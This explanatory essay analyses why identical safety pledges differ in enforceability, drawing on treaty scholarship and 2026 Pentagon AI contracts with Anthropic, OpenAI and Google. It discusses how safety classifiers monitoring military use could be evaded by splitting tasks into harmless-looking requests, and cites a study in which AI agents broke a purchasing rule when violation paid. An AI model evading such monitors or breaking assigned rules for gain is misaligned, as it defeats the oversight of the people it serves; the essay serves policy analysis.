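# Why identical public safety commitments can hide different enforcement realities

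## What makes one promise binding and the same words elsewhere nominal

A safety commitment is a public promise to do or not do something in order to prevent harm. Governments make these promises in arms control treaties, clothing brands in factory codes of conduct, and AI companies in contracts, joint pledges and published policies about their own models. The public usually sees a commitment as a sentence or two, but whether anyone can enforce it depends on other provisions. Lawyers and political scientists have studied these provisions for decades, mostly in treaties.

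Suppose a company sells camera-search software to two cities, Alderton and Birchwick. Both contracts contain the sentence "The city will not use this system to track people who are not suspected of a crime" and set the same fine for a breach. In Alderton, an outside arbitrator decides who counts as suspected, the company's auditors read the search logs every month, and the city must give a year's notice before dropping the clause. In Birchwick, the police chief decides who counts as suspected, nobody outside the police sees the logs, and the city can drop the clause without notice. A confidential letter also exempts Birchwick's intelligence unit. Both cities post the sentence on their websites, but residents who read only the website cannot tell how the promise is enforced.

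Alderton's commitment is binding because someone other than the promisor can establish a breach and act on it. A promise that the promisor cannot physically break unnoticed is also binding. Birchwick's commitment has the same words but is nominal, because no one is in a position to enforce it. Real pairs are less clear-cut. In February 2026, talks between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon stalled over two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). A day later, its rival OpenAI announced a signed contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "the same two red lines" (uses that a party says it will never permit), plus a third.

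### The terms around the sentence

The Alderton and Birchwick contracts differ in four enforcement terms: interpretive authority, monitoring rights, the exit clause and the side agreement. A fifth term, the remedy, is identical in both and does not help much.

Interpretive authority is the power to decide what the words of a promise require. Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, counts "auto-interpretation", where a state reads an ambiguous term for itself, among the informal ways governments loosen a treaty without amending it. Monitoring rights are rights to inspect, receive data or run checks that could reveal a breach. They vary a good deal even among agreements on similar subjects. Barbara Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, drew a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found monitoring provisions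 in just over half, some relying on self-reports and others on an outside body. An intergovernmental organisation had a formal part in monitoring in 63 per cent of disarmament agreements, compared with under a quarter of other security agreements.

An exit clause lets a party end, suspend or rewrite the commitment. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties have one, that the usual notice is twelve or six months, and that most require no reasons. He compares such clauses to insurance because states will promise more, and more states will join, if they can get out of a bargain that goes wrong. But partners who fear a sudden departure invest less in compliance. The terms of an exit clause are therefore much more informative than its presence. Many bilateral investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after termination, in contrast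 to Birchwick's overnight exit.

A side agreement is a separate arrangement, often confidential, that changes how the public text works. It does not have to be written down. Helfer lists unwritten supplementary accords and gentleman's agreements among informal devices, and quotes an older observation that practice may leave written authority "ignored, or totally redefined".

The remedy is what the injured or enforcing party gets once someone proves a breach: money, an order, expulsion or withdrawal of service. Unlike most ordinary commercial contracts, a safety promise protects someone who hasn't signed it, in this case the resident whom the police might track. The remedy belongs to the software company, which may prefer keeping the customer to enforcing the promise.

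A promise that lacks these provisions may still be binding. About half the treaties in Koremenos's sample have no dispute resolution clause, and formal punishment provisions appear in almost half of the economic and human rights agreements and in far fewer of the environmental and security ones. Koremenos (2011) suggests that the situation may not call for the clause, or that another feature of the agreement may serve the same purpose. A missing clause matters when the promisor would gain from a breach, but countries that settle on a common technical standard, for instance, have little to gain by abandoning it.

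### Precise wording without a judge

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed a scale for international commitments that separates the wording from the machinery behind it. It has three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the actor. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have given third parties the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. All three are matters of degree, and each can vary independently of the others. Abbott and colleagues place some well-known agreements as follows:

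| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Early European competition law | High | Low | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The US–Soviet treaties are exact and legally binding but give an outside judge hardly any role. The same is true of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Helsinki Final Act is also precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues point out that a declaration that binds no one could have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute.

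Vague words can still be binding. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase that would mean little by itself, but courts and agencies have built up precedents that make it steadily more precise. Without such institutions, interpreting imprecise norms falls mostly to "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern", which in Birchwick means the police chief.

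A more precise commitment can delegate less authority. At the 1998 Rome conference, where governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime because it did not want to give the court broad authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* likewise treats precision as a sign of more legalization but possibly less delegation. An exact figure also does not always constrain people more than a loose phrase. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example to show that a rule's effect depends partly on how its subjects understand it: drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour might slow down for "drive slowly" and ignore a limit of 55.

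The enforcement terms map onto this scale only roughly. Giving an outsider the authority to interpret or monitor a commitment is a form of delegation. An exit clause lowers obligation by an amount that depends on who judges whether the conditions for using it are met. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict certain rights when they judge that there is a public emergency, but the convention's institutions supervise that judgement. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A side agreement made in a private letter doesn't affect the score if the person scoring the published text never sees the letter.

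### Promises that the organisation itself does not follow

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves it. Sociologists had already noticed that formal rules and daily work can be only loosely connected. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many policies and offices because governments, professions and the public expect them, and that adoption brings legitimacy and resources even when the policy doesn't help with the work, or gets in the way, as it often does. Managers then keep the policy without reorganising the work around it. They keep goals ambiguous, avoid data on results and turn inspection into ceremony, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Accrediting agencies, boards and government offices cooperate, since they tend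 to take credentials at face value. As a result, organisations in the same industry look alike on paper but differ widely in practice. None of this requires fraud, and Meyer and Rowan add that committed staff often make things work "backstage", so practice can also be better than one would expect from the official controls.

Share buybacks are an unusually measurable case. A company announces that it will buy its own shares, and investors tend to welcome the news. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed such plans at large American corporations over six years. The plans were fairly standard. Boards approved them, and they typically named a number of shares but no date. Some companies then bought the shares, while others bought a small fraction or none. Companies were more likely to leave a plan unfulfilled where the chief executive had power over the board, which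 should have held the company to its promise.

From January 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to disclose each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought back, though they still had no duty to buy any. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked the 365 buyback programmes announced in 2004 and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other reasons why firms were keener to buy in 2004, but this one is close to ideal because the monitoring changed while the promise stayed the same.

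### A simple model of deterrence

Gary Becker's (1968) model in *Crime and Punishment* helps explain why monitoring might matter. In the model, a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the gain from the offence, f the punishment and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility of offending is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − p·f, so if abstaining yields nothing, the person offends whenever Y is greater than p·f.

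For a safety promise it helps to break p into the steps that must all happen before anyone pays. A breach is deterred when

P(detected) × P(ruled a breach) × P(promise still in force) × penalty > gain

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. Let the gain from secretly tracking people be worth 20 to either city, and let the penalty be 100 in both contracts.

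- **Alderton:** 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 37.8. This exceeds 20, so the promise deters.
- **Birchwick:** 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5. This is far below 20, so it does not.

The fine is the same in Alderton and Birchwick, but the expected penalty is about 25 times higher in Alderton. Birchwick would need a fine of more than 1,333 to make up for its other terms. Even perfect detection would raise its expected penalty only to 15, because the police chief would still interpret the wording and the city could still withdraw. Alderton's arrangement is also fragile. If its detection rate fell to 0.1 and nothing else changed, its expected penalty would drop from 37.8 to 6.3. Birchwick's confidential letter lowers the middle term, since tracking by an exempt unit is not a breach.

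*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example using a real statutory penalty. A company can comply with a data-protection law for 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), or defect and risk a fine of 250 crore plus a reputational loss of 100 crore. With a 15 per cent chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, defection costs 52.5 crore on average, so the company complies. It would comply at any probability above about 3 per cent. The paper concludes that the limiting factor is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches, not the size of the fine.

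That conclusion depends on the fine already being large. In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the detection rate. Becker mentions the common view among people with judicial experience that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and remarks that none of the prominent theories explains it. For written promises, the difference may be more mundane, since raising the penalty only requires writing a larger number, while inspection requires staff, money and access.

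The model leaves out at least one kind of harm that promisors can suffer without any ruling. Averell Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, argues that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Withdrawal can be lawful, so a state can lose these agreements even when no penalty clause applies. But other states can react to a withdrawal because it is public, and a promisor loses no trust over a breach that nobody detects.

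Becker's model also overlooks people who believe in the promise. It puts law-abidingness into a catch-all variable with income and much else, which is fair enough for his purposes but hides the fact that an engineer or compliance officer may refuse to break a rule even when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave AI agents an environmental purchasing rule and a list of suppliers on which the certified ones cost nearly twice as much as the others. Naming a penalty could weaken the legal obligation by turning it into a calculation that favoured violation. Compliance under identical conditions differed by 46 percentage points across twelve models, and some treated the rule as binding however the researchers worded it. It is unclear how far this carries over to human staff, but it suggests that a single deterrence formula will not fit every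 actor.

Technical controls differ from penalties because they prevent a breach instead of punishing it. If camera software blocks any search for a person unless the user enters a case number, the size of the fine hardly matters. OpenAI relies partly on this approach in its Pentagon contract, with cloud-only deployment and classifiers, which are programs that screen how customers use a model. Such controls are unreliable if the arrangement for deciding who may change them is weak.

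### Why the public sees only the sentence

Even when an agreement is public, the provisions that determine how binding it is are easy to miss. Treaty drafters usually put them at the end, among the final clauses, and Helfer notes that scholars long ignored exit and escape provisions or dismissed them as boilerplate. Whoever makes the promise has little reason to point out weak provisions. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

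Some public safety commitments have no enforcement behind them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies provide no forum in which a company must justify its safety decisions and no body that can impose consequences, and that companies revise these commitments on their own.

In other cases the terms exist, but the parties keep them private. OpenAI published only an extract it chose from its Pentagon agreement, which it called "the relevant language". The Intercept, a news outlet, had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes those records.

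## The Pentagon's AI contracts: the same two limits in three companies' terms

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo intended to stop suppliers from restricting how it used their products. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). That phrase, which also appears as "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a product for anything the law allows. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Those constraints could include filters inside a product as well as clauses in a contract.

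The Pentagon already had prototype agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would accept the new standard only with two exceptions, and the talks collapsed. OpenAI accepted it on 27 February and Google on 27 April. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that their AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, though each qualifies this differently.

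### The wording side by side

No complete contract is public, and the evidence for the three sets of terms varies in quality. Anthropic's chief executive has described its terms, but no contract language is available. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported partly autonomous weapons and lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected to weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" because current models are too unreliable, and to mass domestic surveillance because the law has not caught up with AI. OpenAI published extracts from its signed contract on 28 February and two more sentences on 2 March, after a public backlash.

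Google's wording comes from The Information, a technology news outlet. Its report relied on an anonymous source, and the full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report. Parts of the report have since been confirmed. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its Pentagon contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), and a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The Information is still the only source for the clause on adjusting filters, which eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) describes.

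| | Anthropic (requested) | OpenAI (signed) | Google (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Company's description | Extracts that the company published | Press reports |
| General permission | Lawful use, with two exceptions | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". 2 March: "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | "not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance" |
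| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | Will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Same "should not" wording for autonomous weapons, "including target selection", that lack "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Safety filters | No wording public | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request |

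OpenAI's headline red line on weapons has no conditions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." But its contract clause applies only where some rule already requires human control. Google's reported clause is broader in that it mentions target selection, but its closing phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the clause would allow mass surveillance with a human supervisor. Google's spokesperson publicly used almost the same sentence, with the same ambiguity. OpenAI's March text omits the word "mass", so it could protect even a single American, but only from intentional surveillance.

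### Who decides what the limits mean

Each red line involves two promises. The company promises the public that nobody will use its AI in a certain way, and the department promises the company that it won't use the AI that way. The company can keep its promise to the public only if it can enforce the contract against the department.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the way a contract frames its limits "determines who has interpretive authority". Under the exceptions to lawful use that Anthropic wanted, a mass surveillance programme would breach the contract even if the department's lawyers concluded that it was legal. OpenAI accepted limits that mostly refer to existing law and department policy, so the same legal opinion would settle the question in the department's favour, at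 least until somebody overturned it. A contractor that disagrees must go through a disputes process that may take months or years, which is why Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment".

This argument combines the exceptions with the authority to interpret them, which a contract could separate. Under the exceptions alone, the department would still be the first to interpret "mass" and "fully autonomous," just as it is with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. Anthropic reportedly also wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits, which would have shifted much more of that authority away from the department. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who seems to have seen the same difference: "Anthropic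 may have wanted more operational control than we did." Even an exception alone makes a breach easier to establish, because an arbitrator could find that the department had tracked a million Americans without having to decide whether the Constitution allowed it.

A limit that repeats the law can still add a remedy, as Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* OpenAI could not normally sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat an unlawful search as a breach of its own agreement and, by its own account, terminate the contract. This remedy does not cover surveillance that the law permits, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* infers from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance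 legal. Altman has said he is worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal.

OpenAI's March amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and then names the Fourth Amendment and two intelligence statutes. Those words could simply assure readers that the ban on domestic surveillance agrees with the law, or they could limit the ban to surveillance that those laws already prohibit. Tillipman finds the sentence unclear on its face but leans towards the second reading, because the other limits in the extract also depend on authorities that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI could reasonably reply that American courts generally prefer a reading that gives every clause some effect, and a ban on what is already illegal would add very little.

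The word "intentionally" may matter more. If an analyst used the model to study a foreign network and the output included profiles of two hundred Americans, the department could argue that the profiles were incidental, because the contract extract does not define domestic surveillance. American intelligence law has long made this distinction. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act forbids intentionally targeting Americans, but agencies still collect Americans' messages with foreign targets. Tillipman warns that without a definition that covers foreseeable by-products, or a procedure for handling them, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

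The amendment's next sentence states that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". A Pentagon lawyer who later wanted to read the limit more narrowly would find it awkward to contradict this. But a flat prohibition would have been stronger than a statement of what one party understands, and "deliberate" has the same problem as "intentionally".

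Google's reported terms are weaker still. In a contract, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should" often expresses an expectation and "not intended for" describes a purpose. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. The contract reportedly also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google could still object to an unlawful decision, but the department's own lawyers would judge whether it was lawful.

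OpenAI's published extract contains no such sentence, but OpenAI's practice may be closer to Google's than the wording suggests. Tillipman quotes Altman telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

### The Pentagon's case for the last word

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic accountability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, describes "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. An AI company's chief executive is not part of that chain. If he could decide during a war which weapons count as fully autonomous, he would be making military policy even though voters cannot remove him.

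Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. Some critics of the contracts share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which researches the AI industry, told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to have the power to make decisions in warfare (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

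Pentagon officials also say they do not want to do the things the two red lines cover. Emil Michael, the department's lead AI negotiator, said it conducts no unlawful domestic surveillance and has strict policies on human oversight of weapons. The department also worries that a supplier with a right to enforce its own limits might switch off a system during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms partly because they removed this risk.

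The argument is strongest when a vendor wants to judge individual operations, but weaker when both sides exclude a category of use in advance, because the government would have agreed to the exclusion and could buy from someone else. Tillipman notes that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time, and that federal purchases of commercial software normally start from the vendor's standard terms. Where Congress has not yet considered what AI can do with a kind of data, "any lawful use" also leaves the choice to the executive branch rather than to elected lawmakers. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, but Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI.

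### Does OpenAI's contract freeze today's law?

If a limit refers to department policy, the department can weaken it by changing the policy. OpenAI says its contract prevents this. According to its announcement, the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and use of its models must meet those standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. If the contract works this way, it gives OpenAI more protection than a term that only requires lawful use.

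The best evidence for the claim is that the contract includes a date, "dtd 25 January 2023", when it cites Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Tillipman thinks the date offers limited support for OpenAI's reading, and that the answer depends on contract language the company has not published.

In a much less favourable analysis published by the AI research lab Answer.AI, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that "lawful" refers to the law in force when the contract is performed. They rely partly on *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). In 1871 a railroad had given a couple free lifetime passes to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court refused to enforce the old bargain. Howard and Versweyveld also cite *United States v. Winstar*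 (1996), in which savings banks had agreed to obey "all applicable statutes". The Court read that phrase as a duty to follow the law as it changed, not as a promise that it would stay the same.

Neither case fits OpenAI's problem exactly. In *Mottley*, the new law made it illegal to honour the contract, whereas the Pentagon could loosen its weapons policy and still lawfully follow the older, stricter version. *Winstar* confirmed that a contract cannot stop Congress from legislating, but the government lost and was liable for damages because it had promised the banks favourable accounting treatment that Congress later abolished. A well-drafted clause might therefore leave the government free to change its rules but make it pay damages if it used the model under the new ones. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce even an explicit freeze against the government, since courts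 do not usually hold it liable for the effects of general public acts on its contracts.

Their argument from the drafting is harder to answer. Parties that want to fix the law at a certain date can use a freezing clause, found mostly in international investment agreements, but the published extract has none. The date appears only in a sentence about testing AI systems before deployment, and Howard and Versweyveld read even that sentence as describing the directive without creating a new duty. The limit on directing autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The years in the surveillance clause do not help OpenAI either, since the "National Security Act of 1947" is the name of a statute that Congress has amended many times.

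A successful freeze would also preserve less than readers would expect from the red line. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development, and again before fielding. Some are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. A weapon could therefore satisfy the directive even though most readers would think OpenAI had ruled it out.

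The dispute began to matter in practice in June 2026, when Trump's memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Testing is the only subject to which the contract attaches a date. If a new directive shortened the tests, OpenAI would have grounds to insist on the 2023 standard, while Howard and Versweyveld would expect the new standard to apply.

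### What the safety stack can enforce

OpenAI argues that its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's were because it runs the model in its own cloud, controls the safety stack and places security-cleared staff alongside government users. The safety stack is the set of classifiers, refusals, access limits and monitoring around a model. OpenAI says other AI companies have weakened such safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Tillipman agrees that the stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can block a use before it happens.

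Cloud-only deployment means that the model stays on servers and the department sends it requests over a network. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself (edge deployment), which the contract does not provide. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less relevant to decisions made before a weapon is launched. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Anthropic's model Claude proposed targets during the 2026 Iran campaign through Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. A model in a data centre can do this, and keeping it there does not ensure that a person examines each target carefully.

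OpenAI relies on classifiers to detect prohibited requests, and says it can update them and use them to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A request to name everyone who attended a rally should be fairly easy to recognise. Classifiers would have more trouble with a table of device codes and timestamps, which does not show who bought the data or under what authority. They would also have more trouble if an analyst split a task into several harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so an outsider cannot tell how often the classifiers would miss a prohibited use.

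Cleared staff could fill some of these gaps if they see enough of the work. OpenAI promises engineers on site and safety researchers "in the loop", but does not explain whether they can read or stop individual requests. These staff also could not tell the public about a classified breach. Biddle reports that the 27 February contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely, and that the Google and xAI documents released so far contain no such section.

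Google says it provides access to its commercial models through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which the customer's software sends requests, including on Google's own infrastructure. More than 600 Google employees urged the company to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Anthropic had strict red lines, but it did not have a clear view of how the military used its tools either. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used them in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

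Control of the filters also creates a conflict within OpenAI's terms. The department may use the model for all lawful purposes, yet OpenAI claims full discretion over software that can block some of them. Tillipman asks which provision controls if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. Both sides could cite the published text. It makes the permission "consistent with" established safety and oversight protocols, which OpenAI could say include its classifiers, but also with "operational requirements", which the department would presumably define itself. Tillipman notes that the result is odd if OpenAI's account is right, because the Pentagon rejected Anthropic to avoid having a private company constrain the military, then signed a deal that lets another company do so through its servers.

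The government's other documents suggest that it would not accept this for long. Hegseth's January memo favours models without constraints on lawful military uses. Trump's June memorandum goes further, telling agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. Taken literally, that would cover a classifier that blocks a lawful request after OpenAI updates it on its own. The memorandum gives officials a reason to seek new terms, though it does not change existing contracts. The Intercept also obtained a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final agreement does not contain this language.

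Commercial pressure works in the same direction. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

Under its reported contract, Google must help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request, which settles the conflict in the government's favour. The filters may still stop a careless or rogue analyst, but they give little protection against a use the department has approved.

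### Bought location data under each set of terms

Surveillance with purchased data is a good test because Amodei used it to explain why lawful use was not enough for him. He wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

Suppose an army office buys six months of phone location records for an American city from a data broker. An analyst asks the model to list the phones present at two protests and work out where their owners live. The analyst also asks which phones repeatedly came near a suspected foreign agent, and most of those phones belong to Americans. The department's lawyers approve both searches.

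| Terms | Search for protesters | Search around the foreign agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's requested exceptions | Breach | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably no breach | No breach |
| OpenAI, 2 March | Breach on the natural reading | Probably no breach |
| Google, as reported | Contrary to the stated intention, but Google has no veto | Probably no breach |

Axios reported that Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on the bulk collection of Americans' public information, including location data from brokers, and that the Pentagon refused. The protest search would have violated that ban even though it was legal. The search around the foreign agent begins with bulk data on Americans, but Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence, so without the proposed clause it is hard to tell whether Anthropic would have prohibited it.

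OpenAI's original extract restricted only the "unconstrained" monitoring of "private information". Axios pointed out that this did not explicitly cover public information, which by its account includes data bought from brokers. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the military may use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions. Even the protest search would probably have complied if the department's lawyers had found such a mission for it.

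The March amendment changed that. It extends the ban to tracking "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", and a list of protesters' homes fits that description well. The department could defend the search only by reading "consistent with applicable laws" to mean that the ban goes no further than existing law, or by claiming that device codes are not identifiable, which would be hard to argue after asking for home addresses. The search around the foreign agent would probably still be allowed, because the department could call the Americans in the results incidental. If the office had belonged to the National Security Agency, neither search could have used OpenAI's services without a new agreement, according to OpenAI. But the company reports this as something the department "affirmed" and does not quote a clause.

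Under Google's reported terms, the protest search looks like the domestic mass surveillance that both sides agreed "should not" happen. Google could complain, but the department could reply that the search was lawful and that a human analyst supervised it.

The chance of stopping the protest search also depends on the filters. OpenAI's classifiers might well catch it, since the request mentions protests and home addresses, but OpenAI would then have to keep blocking a search that the department considered legal. A Google filter might catch it too, but the department could ask Google to change the filter and then run the search again.

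## The Pentagon contracts under strain: exit, retaliation and the released records

Suppose the army office runs its search for protesters on OpenAI's model, the classifiers miss it, and OpenAI finds out a month later. What OpenAI can do then depends on the type of contract it signed, which it has not disclosed. Tillipman notes that OpenAI has used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably.

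Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can order changes on its own authority and end the contract whenever it likes. A contractor that objects usually has to keep working and bring a claim later under the Contract Disputes Act. If it wins, it usually gets money. That is a reasonable remedy for an unpaid invoice, but damages normally compensate a contractor for its own losses. OpenAI may not have lost anything when the army tracked the protesters, and the army may even have paid for the search.

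The Pentagon may not be using ordinary contracts for AI, though. Anthropic's July 2025 deal was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside the main federal procurement rules, and Tillipman says much of the reporting suggests that the newer deals take the same form. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements, so a company has only the remedies it negotiated. A careful negotiator might get better terms than the standard rules provide, such as a right to suspend service while an arbitrator decides a dispute. But a company that settled its terms in a few days, as OpenAI did, might have few remedies.

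Claude reached classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven system. When a developer supplies its model through another company, the limits on the model's use may appear only in the commercial agreement between the two, and the developer may have no direct claim against the department.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the department broke the terms. Tillipman replies that termination comes after the conduct. By the time OpenAI left, the army would already have its list of protesters. The company would also have to withdraw the model from every legitimate task to stop one use it considers a breach.

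In wartime the company might not be able to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude during the Iran campaign, and that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A threat to leave can still deter a breach, particularly if the department would struggle to replace the model. But that difficulty also gives the government more reason to stop the company from leaving.

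### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic never tested these remedies because its dispute was about accepting new terms, not a breach of the old ones. Judge Rita Lin's 27 August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what happened to the company.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger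 to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both men still expected up to six more months of service, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as necessary. The government could therefore leave on its own schedule, while Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by ending service the same day.

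More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These projections come from a company that needed to prove harm in court, though Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them. A preliminary injunction on 26 March limited the damage, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Anthropic's refusal also attracted customers, and Tillipman mentions that a user boycott over OpenAI's deal helped make Claude the top app in Apple's App Store.

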